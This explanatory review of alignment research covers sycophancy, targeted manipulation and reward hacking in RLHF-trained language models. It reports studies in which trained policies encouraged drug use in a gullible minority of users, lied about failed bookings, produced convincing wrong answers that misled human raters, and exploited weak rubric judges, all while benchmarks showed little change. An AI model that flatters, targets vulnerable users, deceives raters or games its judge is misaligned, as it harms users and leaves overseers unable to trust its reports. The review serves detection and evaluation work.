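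Replacing people with an LLM judge doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favor agreement. For each value, they had a model write one rubric promoting it and one promoting its opposite, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of GRPO, a small Llama model showed more inappropriate agreement when trained with the promoting rubric than with the opposing one, for all 20 values. The average gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end. For randomly chosen values, the promoting rubric increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so the risk depends on how a particular rubric defines a value.

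The same study is relevant to OpenAI's suspicion that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The profiles were synthetic, so these figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in real products. But they show that a test run without a user's profile or history can understate how sycophantic a model is when it has them.

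## Simulated users: when sycophancy benchmarks miss learned manipulation

OpenAI's release checks for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o did not include a sycophancy test. An experiment published five months earlier suggests that such a test can miss even severe failures. In *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on ratings from simulated users, then tested them on two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark. Some of the trained models encouraged drug use or lied to users, yet their scores barely changed.

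### Training on simulated ratings

The starting policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model that had already gone through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for the conversations. Training then repeated three steps:

1. The policy talks with simulated users, whose part a second language model plays.
2. A language model rates the policy's replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.
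3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. An algorithm called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

KTO resembles DPO but needs only individual answers marked good or bad, rather than pairs of answers. That suits chat products, where users rate one answer at a time.

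In the first experiments every user was *gameable*, meaning that a harmful or dishonest reply could win a good rating. The team built four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What the policy learned | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft | To encourage it | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success or steer the user away from booking | 2.9 | 8.3 |
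| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something risky | To leave out the dangers | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Politics: the question reveals the user's views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view | 6.8 | 9.6 |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training, although the starting policy almost never gave them outside the advice conversations. KTO can only reinforce replies that the policy produces, so small differences between fairly ordinary replies were apparently enough to start the shift toward harmful ones.

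### Targeting 2% of users

Many people who ask for help with an addiction want honest advice, so assuming that they all reward encouragement is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some users, called gameable, still rewarded encouragement, while the others rated constructive advice highly. Each conversation began with a user profile, similar to a chatbot's memory, that described gameable users as easily convinced by the therapist and the others as independent.

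Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while treating everyone else appropriately. These are the average ratings from each group:

| Policy | Gameable users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with all users gameable | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% of users gameable | 6.50 | 7.14 |

The second policy would draw complaints as soon as an ordinary user tried it. The third pleased both groups more than the untrained model did. In a population with 2% gameable users, its average rating rises by

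$$0.02 \times 2.20 + 0.98 \times 0.35 \approx 0.39,$$

and almost nine-tenths of that gain comes from people who received good advice. Breaking the ratings down by type of user would not expose the problem, because the users who received the worst advice were also happier with it. Someone has to judge the replies themselves.

Even then, an average can hide the problem. In an invented example, 2% of replies are harmful before training. Training raises this to 90% for the gameable users, who make up 2% of the population, and changes nothing for the rest. The overall rate becomes

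$$0.98 \times 2\% + 0.02 \times 90\% = 3.76\%.$$

If a developer checks 500 random conversations before training and 500 after, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points, so an increase of 1.76 points could be mistaken for noise. Only about ten of the 500 conversations involve gameable users. If the developer instead checked 100 conversations with only gameable users after training, they would find about 90 harmful replies, compared with 2 before training.

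A larger random sample would eventually reveal the increase, but a larger benchmark might still miss it if none of its prompts includes a user profile, which contains the cue that triggers the harmful behavior.

A policy can learn to identify gameable users from a cue unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, the policy learned to tell them apart when the profiles differed only in whether the person liked red or blue. When the openings were identical, it relied on the user's next message and made more mistakes. In that setting, about 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users.

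### What the benchmarks recorded

The two sycophancy tests came from SycophancyEval: its quiz questions with hints from the user, and a test of how much a user's opinion of a poem, argument or math solution changes the model's feedback on it. The toxicity test, RealToxicityPrompts, has the model complete each sentence 25 times and counts how often at least one completion is toxic. Lower is better in every column:

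| Policy | Sycophancy, quiz answers | Sycophancy, feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The policy that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the untrained model on all three tests. The booking policy's scores did not change, and the advice policy's improved.

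The advice policy is evidence that what these policies learned can show up outside the kind of conversation they trained on. It had never trained on bookings, but it lied about them anyway, and its average rating in booking conversations was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the untrained model. Its dishonesty didn't show up on the benchmarks, where quiz questions give a model no opportunity to lie about a failed booking.

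The quiz benchmark did detect part of the change in two of the policies. Its score averages the effects of three hints, one of which points toward the right answer. The hint most relevant to sycophancy, a wrong suggestion from the user, lowered accuracy by 8 points before training, 15 points after therapy training with all users gameable, and 17 points after political training. With 1,070 questions, those increases are probably more than noise, and a developer who looked at this hint separately would have seen the effect roughly double. But for the policy that targeted 2% of users, the drop was only 5 points, so looking at the hint separately would not have helped.

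None of the three benchmarks measures math or coding ability, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened to math or coding scores. But the sycophancy tests were much more closely related to the failure than a math exam is, and they still missed most of it.

### Safety data that improves scores only

Developers often mix safety examples into later training so that a model keeps its earlier good behavior. Williams and colleagues tried this with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. It did not reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples, and a second safety dataset did little better.

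On the benchmarks, however, the policy trained with HH-RLHF looked much safer than the original model, with less than half its quiz sycophancy score and a third of its toxicity score. This is probably because the safety examples resemble the benchmark prompts more than they resemble the therapy conversations, where user ratings kept rewarding encouragement. A developer who added this data and reran the benchmarks would have concluded that training had made the model safer.

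The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the thumbs-up examples. This filtering often reduced the harm, but no version of it worked everywhere, and it failed in two ways.

In booking conversations, the policy stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and started talking users out of making them. When one user wanted a film festival pass, it replied that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. The filter missed this nudging, even though it could see the tool's error and the filter's instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole. As long as the ratings reward manipulation, removing one form of it encourages another that is harder to detect.

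In therapy conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the policy became harmful anyway. According to the team, mildly bad replies still received higher ratings than good ones, and the policy extrapolated from that difference to much worse replies. If so, removing every clearly harmful example from the training data is not enough to prevent a policy from becoming harmful.

### Assumptions and later evidence

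The simulations make manipulation unusually rewarding. The booking tool always fails, people who take the risky option always have a good experience, and gameable users in the therapy scenario always reward validation. Real people are less consistent, so they would give the policy a weaker signal to learn from. GPT-4o-mini also made most of the harm judgments.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is partly unrealistic, but say they set out to show that such behavior can emerge, not how often it does. They also argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback. The team adds in a LessWrong post, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. If 2% of a million rated conversations involve gameable users, there are 20,000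 gameable examples. This is plausible, but raising the share in an experiment of fixed size also raises the number, so the results don't show which matters more.

Most of the results come from one model with 8 billion parameters. The team repeated the main experiments with three Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behavior increased in those too. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

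The paper relies on a separate study for evidence from real people. In that study, RLHF appeared to teach models to mislead human raters. This support is now weaker because Carroll later co-wrote a critique of the study, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll). The GPT-4o incident is a real case of harmful flattery after training on user ratings, but OpenAI's account does not suggest that the model singled out a vulnerable minority.

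*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies misalignment in models that compete for the approval of simulated audiences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with real participants in the US, the UK and India on public policy, finance and health. It measures both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change, so it tests the failure more directly than a quiz with hints. Neither paper replicates the earlier experiment with a 2% minority. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that user profiles increase inappropriate agreement, which is relevant to newer models but doesn't show whether training had taught any of them to target particular users.

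### Finding the targeted users

The most direct check is to read the policy's replies to the kinds of conversation it trained on. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports that, in its filtering experiments, the share of therapy conversations rejected by the filter rose to almost 100% during training. A developer who recorded that rate would have seen the problem without running any benchmark. But if only 2% of users were gameable, the overall rejection rate could stay low, so the developer would also need to break the rate down by type of user.

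A developer can test for learned manipulation by giving the policy the same message twice and changing only the user's profile. Williams and colleagues tried this with a message from a restaurant owner who had been shouting at his staff and his wife. When the profile described him as open to feedback, the policy encouraged him to explore the causes of his anger. When it described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, the policy told him to yell more often. The test needs only two replies per prompt and someone to compare them, but the developer has to guess which trait matters, and few developers would think to test a trait such as favorite color.

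Grouping users by their past ratings would avoid that guess. A developer could have an independent judge mark harmful replies, find the users who gave those replies a thumbs-up, and check how the policy responds to them in other conversations. The judge makes mistakes too. GPT-4o-mini often did not label encouraging someone to overeat or overspend as harmful unless its input also showed that the user was gullible, so the judge needs the user's profile as well as the reply.

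The policy's written reasoning is a less reliable guide. When the team asked a therapy policy to reason before answering, the reasoning almost always described its harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor that looked only for stated bad intentions would miss most of these cases. Comparing the reasoning for two versions of the same user revealed more. The reasoning for the gameable version included a plan to avoid mentioning the negative consequences of his addiction, while the reasoning for the other included a plan to remind him of them.

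Outside evaluators usually can't inspect training conversations, but they can add user profiles to public benchmarks. When a reader of the LessWrong post asked whether this would expose the harmful behavior, a member of the team guessed that scores would get much worse, and that developers could afford to run such tests regularly on the memories of all their users. The team member predicted that the tests would catch some of the harmful behavior but probably not all of it.

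## Human approval against correctness: a disputed experiment

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and relied on an experiment with paid raters for evidence about real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after training. Approval rose, correctness hardly changed, and people accepted more of the wrong answers. (A different team compared ten reward models in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*.) The training setup has since drawn serious criticism.

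Wen and colleagues used an answer key to grade the policy and, unusually, the people judging it. This let them count how often those people accepted a wrong answer as correct.

### Three rewards, two tasks

The experiment depends on keeping three quantities apart:

- **True correctness**, $R^{*}$, is whether the answer is right according to the key.
- **Human judgment**, $R^{\text{human}}$, is one person's verdict under a time limit.
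- **The training reward**, $R^{\text{train}}$, is an automatic substitute for human judgment, and the only one of the three that the policy trains on.

The training reward imitates human judgments, so the team expected a policy that exploits the reward's errors to mislead people too, even though no person scored the policy's answers during training. Such a failure is hard to notice because developers who read a few sample answers can also be misled.

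| | Reading | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | QuALITY: passages of about 5,000 tokens | APPS: algorithm problems with 34 tests each, on average |
| Policy's output | One of two answers, with an argument for it | A Python program |
| Right if | It matches the choice of several readers who had no time limit | It passes every test |
| Starting model | Llama-2-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-7B |
| Raters | 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students | 10 students with Python experience |
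| Time limit | 3 minutes, with the passage available | 10 minutes, with the option to run their own tests |

The team trained the reading policy with PPO in two settings. One used a task-specific reward model, fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. The other used a general reward model, fitted to Chatbot Arena votes.

For programming, the team had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in APPS and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

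Raters did not know which version of the policy had written an answer, never saw the same question twice and earned more for correct verdicts. They rated their confidence that the answer was right on a five-step scale. Confidence above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

### More approval, more mistakes

| Setting | Rise in approval, in points | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
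|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as right, rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. In the first setting, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

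Wen and colleagues also checked whether the result came from a few gullible raters, or from raters making less effort with the trained policy's answers. Error rates rose for most raters in all three settings (71%, 76% and 90%). Raters used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading policy, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

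The programming result has the weakest statistical support. It came from only ten raters, and the increase in their error rates had a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value was 0.003 in both reading settings.

### Comparing the same mistakes

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the policy got wrong. Otherwise, the rate could have risen just because training had corrected the mistakes that were easiest to spot.

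In an invented example, raters accept 20% of wrong answers to easy-to-check questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard-to-check ones, whichever version wrote them. Training corrects 30 of the easy-to-check mistakes and changes nothing else:

| Wrong answers counted | Easy to check | Hard to check | Accepted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, before training | 40 | 40 | 8 + 24 = 32 | 40% |
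| All, after training | 10 | 40 | 2 + 24 = 26 | 52% |
| Both versions wrong, before training | 10 | 40 | 2 + 24 = 26 | 52% |
| Both versions wrong, after training | 10 | 40 | 2 + 24 = 26 | 52% |

The first two rows make the policy look more misleading, although it has only become more accurate. The last two rows correctly show no change.

The restriction works especially well for the reading task. Each question has only two choices, so both versions must have picked the same wrong answer, and the comparison is between two arguments for the same false claim. It works less well for programming, because a program counts as wrong whether it fails one test out of 34 or all of them. If the trained policy's wrong programs were closer to working, people would have had better reason to accept them. The team's published examples are mixed. In one, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the tests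 and the untrained policy's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained policy's program fooled the rater. In another, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% and the untrained policy's passed none. Comparing only programs that pass a similar share of tests would settle this.

The restriction also shrinks the sample. From the 250 questions in each setting, the team chose 200, half where both versions were right and half where both were wrong. The false positive rate is calculated only from the wrong half, or about 100 questions. With one rating per answer, the margin of error on the change would be about 13 points, so the effects are probably real but their size is uncertain.

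### What made the wrong answers convincing

Both versions of the reading policy invented evidence. The untrained policy's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained policy stuck to one answer and supported it with plausible statistics, selective quotations or subtler errors of reasoning.

The trained policy's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the untrained policy's usually failed the first. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters had to rely more on their tests. Training had rewarded the policy for passing two easy tests, so it had apparently learned to satisfy the kind of check that people make.

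The team also tried to detect the wrong programs from the policy's internal activity, but did little better than chance. One possible reason is that the policy did not represent its programs as wrong. A similar method had separated good and bad outputs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Training on true correctness

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the policies' answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imitation rewards. So PPO training alone does not explain the main result.

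On the reading task, this reward improved the choice of answer but not the argument for it, and raters often said they were unsure. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in grade-school math, where training on correctness alone produced accurate solutions that people had trouble evaluating under time pressure. A policy can therefore become harder to judge without learning to persuade, which is another reason to count false positives separately from other rating errors.

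### Stories cut short

Chandna and colleagues posted their critique in December 2025 and later presented a version at ICLR, the machine learning conference where the original paper had appeared. They had set out to extend the experiment, and used the original code to rerun the reading task with the general reward model. The automatic scores again showed the reward rising while accuracy slipped. They also found that each trained policy gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting policy already answered B on 88.5% of questions.

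They traced this to how the code handled the stories:

- **The policy saw only the beginning of each story.** The code cut the text to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that about 86 to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question.
- **The reward model saw none of the story.** It received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, so it could score how plausible the argument sounded but could not check it.

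A policy trained under these conditions can learn to sound correct but has little chance of learning to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues consider both problems major bugs that a developer would want to fix before training a real product. They also object that the paper presented the pipeline as standard without mentioning these features. An appendix table in the paper does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, so readers could not tell that only the reward model received none of the story.

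The code for the programming task had a milder version of this flaw. It cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a policy model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterward, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. In a third run, they kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model:

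| Run | Story text | Accuracy | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, rerun | Shortened for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Fell somewhat | Rose |
| New model and instructions only | Shortened for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Stayed close to chance | No reward hacking reported |
| All repairs | Complete for both | 49% → 72% | Rose |

In the last row, where the policy could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, training mostly improved the answers. In the original experiment, by contrast, accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

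In the middle row, the reward hacking disappeared while the story text was still missing, so the new model or the new instructions must have been enough to remove it. This makes the cause less clear than Chandna and colleagues suggest, because they attribute the hacking entirely to the missing text. The full story explains the large gain in accuracy, which is a separate result.

Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original concern. They looked for training reward rising while accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues were concerned with answers that become more convincing without becoming more correct, which can happen while accuracy stays level.

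Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired policy's remaining mistakes were. Suppose its false positive rate had risen as much as in the original general-reward setting, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Out of 100 answers, the number of wrong ones that people accept would go from

$$51 \times 0.467 \approx 24 \quad\text{to}\quad 28 \times 0.702 \approx 20.$$

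The accuracy figures are consistent with people accepting slightly fewer wrong answers overall while each remaining mistake is much harder to catch.

The critique also covers only one of the three settings. Each run took about three days on eight A100 processors, and the team had a small academic budget. The researchers argue that the task-specific reward model should have the same problem, since it also never saw the story. This is reasonable, but they have not tested it.

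### The original team's answer

Wen and colleagues replied in the first version of the critique. They called their policy a "model organism", a model that researchers build with a known weakness to study its effects. They wrote that they had chosen a flawed reward on purpose but had not prompted, trained or rewarded the policy to deceive people. In their view, using a reward that a policy can exploit does not make the resulting deception intentional. If it did, the hacking in most work on reward hacking would also count as intentional.

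They said that leaving out the story simulated real raters, who don't have time to check a long article for every answer, and noted that earlier studies had also limited what judges could see. They defended the shortened text as common practice in popular training software, and argued that many others can't afford to train on long texts even if large companies may be able to.

The first argument has some merit, because real raters do skip checks. But a hurried rater can still look up a suspicious quotation. The raters in this experiment could do so, whereas the reward model had no source to check. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier studies had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or an opponent who argued for the other answer.

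The argument about cost is weaker. Llama 2 could process 4,096 tokens, more than eight times the limit in the code. Even if many developers shorten their training texts, few would knowingly train a policy on questions it usually can't answer. The reply also seems inconsistent with the paper, which contrasts its "standard, innocuous practices" with earlier experiments that used rewards designed to be exploited.

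### How far the finding stands

Neither side disputes the human measurements. For the reading task, the training reward came from a model that had never seen the passage. People who could read the passage accepted more wrong answers from the trained policies. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to persuade from a judge that can't check its claims, and that the persuasion also works on people who can check them.

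Kirchner and colleagues provide separate evidence that what misleads a model judge can also mislead people. They rewarded a policy for producing wrong math solutions that a smaller model accepted as right. As training continued, people also became worse at judging those solutions. Because the team rewarded deception explicitly, the result doesn't show that the effect arises by accident.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. In the reading settings, the policy usually had no way to learn the right answer, which probably made training favor persuasion far more than it normally would. The 24-point increases should not be used as estimates for commercial models. The critique affects the programming result less, but that result depends on ten raters and a deliberately simple reward. The most informative next step would be to fix the reading experiment and repeat it with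 a new human study.

Of the two faults in the reading setup, a policy that can't see the relevant facts is unrealistic for most training, but a judge that can't see them is common, since users often rate advice before they know how it turns out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the judge's fault alone. Their policy could see the true features of every product, but the simulated shoppers it advised could not. Under ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose steadily, but the average benefit to shoppers fell below zero, so on average they would have done better by buying nothing. In one example, the policy claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

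The team then showed the simulated raters the outcome of the purchase before asking for their ratings, and both satisfaction and benefit rose. So a policy that has all the facts can still learn to mislead a judge that lacks them, and giving the judge better information can reverse the effect. The raters during training were language models, but the new method also did better in a later study with human participants. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that, after RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the evaluator's top rating, while all four kinds of misleading language it tracked became more common.

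### The false positive rate as a measure

The false positive rate is useful whoever is right about the pipeline. It detected either a side effect of normal training, if Wen and colleagues are right, or the effect of a serious bug that the original team had not recognized as one, if Chandna and colleagues are right. In both cases the training reward and human approval rose. An accuracy score would have shown that the policy was not improving, but not that its mistakes had become harder to catch.

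The false positive rate needs to be read alongside accuracy and the share of right answers that raters accept. Accuracy matters because a policy can make fewer mistakes while the remaining ones become more convincing. The share of right answers accepted matters because raters may simply become more lenient. If a friendlier tone makes them accept 10 points more of both right and wrong answers, the false positive rate rises even though they can tell right from wrong as well as before. Greater leniency probably doesn't explain the result in the general-reward reading setting. About half of those answers were right, so an equal increase in acceptance of right and wrong answers would have left the raters' error rate roughly unchanged, but the error rate rose by 7.4 points.

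The result also depends on who the raters are, how long they have and how tired they are. A specialist with an hour might catch mistakes that a freelancer misses in three minutes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that training on the approval of tired overseers could reward fluent summaries that discourage careful checking. A developer should therefore give raters the same time limit for both versions of a policy and mix the two versions' answers in random order, so that tired or careless rating affects both equally.

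The study took about 150 hours of rating, which is expensive for a routine check but much cheaper than training a large model. A developer could reduce the cost by testing only the first and last checkpoints, or by replacing people with an LLM judge. However, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) finds that such judges also accept wrong answers when given a plausible explanation.

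The most important limit is that someone has to know which answers are wrong. Reading questions and programs can be checked against an answer key, but most personal advice can't. Liang and colleagues' method suggests a partial solution, to wait for the outcome and then count how many people had approved of advice that turned out badly. This would work for a purchase or a restaurant booking, but less well for flattery about a poem, because no later event proves the praise wrong.

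## Comparing the training judge with stronger judges

When an answer can't be checked against an answer key or a later outcome, a developer can still compare scores from two judges. The *proxy reward* is the training judge's score, and the *reference reward* is the score from a more trusted judge that is not used in training. If the proxy reward rises but the reference reward does not, this suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge, as in Bai and colleagues' check with two reward models. Wang and colleagues used the same comparison to find when hacking began, with a bias they had planted themselves.

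### The rise and fall of the reference reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized a policy against each small model and scored the results with the large one.

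The reference reward rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains KL divergence with an example. If someone samples answers from the starting policy until one falls in a chosen set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability. Accepting only the best 1% of answers gives a KL divergence of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$.

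These two formulas fit the reference reward, with the starting policy's score set to zero:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

A larger $\alpha$ means faster early improvement, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier and steeper decline. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks:

$$d^{*}_{\text{best-of-}N} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^{*}_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

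Here is a best-of-N curve with invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The proxy reward rises in a straight line with a slope of 1.2, since Gao and colleagues found that it grows roughly in proportion to $d$:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | Proxy reward | Reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
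| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The reference reward peaks at $d = 1/(2 \times 0.25) = 2$, where it equals $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$. Choosing from 60,000 answers improves true quality about as much as choosing from 4, although the proxy reward is four times as high. The difference between the last two columns, the *proxy-reference gap*, grows from 0.32 to 3.13.

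The team chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The RL formula is less satisfactory near the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy reward is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Picking high scores then partly means picking lucky ones, and the share of the proxy gain that is real equals

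$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half the gain is real. The real share is never negative, so this kind of noise makes the true improvement smaller than it looks but can't turn it into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

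Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the reference reward fell less during optimization. Making the policy larger hardly changed where the reference reward peaked. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the reference reward at a given distance, though the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Later studies found similar patterns in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the reference. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reference and varied the proxy's training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest reference reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so each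 tenfold increase in data helped slightly less than the one before. More data therefore delays overoptimization, but the amount needed for each further gain rises rapidly.

### A panel of reference judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI made this comparison for rubric-based rewards in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge marked as met.

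They ran the training in each subject once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of criteria in both subjects. They used the panel, which consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, only for evaluation.

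A policy can improve and exploit its judge at the same time, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. Every 25 steps, they calculated the *exploitation rate*:

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}.$$

In this invented example, the training judge newly credits five criteria in an answer about treating a minor burn:

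| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Reference judges who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 3 | 3 |
| Names at least three signs of infection | 3 | 0 |
| Explains why ice can harm the skin | 2 | 1 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 1 | 3 |
| States how long to cool the burn | 1 | 0 |

All three reference judges reject criteria with a total weight of 4 out of 10, so the exploitation rate is 40%. The rate would be 60% if a majority were enough to reject a criterion, so requiring all three gives a more cautious estimate.

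These are the results on 300 test questions per subject:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can also rise without any new exploitation. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 40 new criteria by chance at every checkpoint. If the policy also learns to satisfy 60 new criteria, the rate is 40%. Later, when the policy learns only 20, the same 40 mistakes make the rate 67%. The two reward curves help rule out this explanation for the weak judge, because the proxy reward kept climbing after the reference reward had leveled off, which a constant number of random mistakes would not cause.

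Scores on HealthBench, an outside benchmark that grades answers to medical questions against physicians' rubrics, tracked the reference reward. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. A developer who compared only the first and last checkpoints would have counted both runs as successes.

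The problem persisted in larger policies. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. Both earned higher reference rewards than the 7-billion-parameter model, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

### How the judges went wrong

The team collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. They sorted nearly all of them into three types:

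- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%).** The criterion asks for several things, such as a drug's dose and its side effects, and the answer supplies only some of them.
- **Reading in what the answer leaves out (35%).** The judge infers a claim that the answer never makes, or accepts a recommendation without the reason that the criterion requires.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The answer discusses the right topic, or a related concept, but not the specific point.

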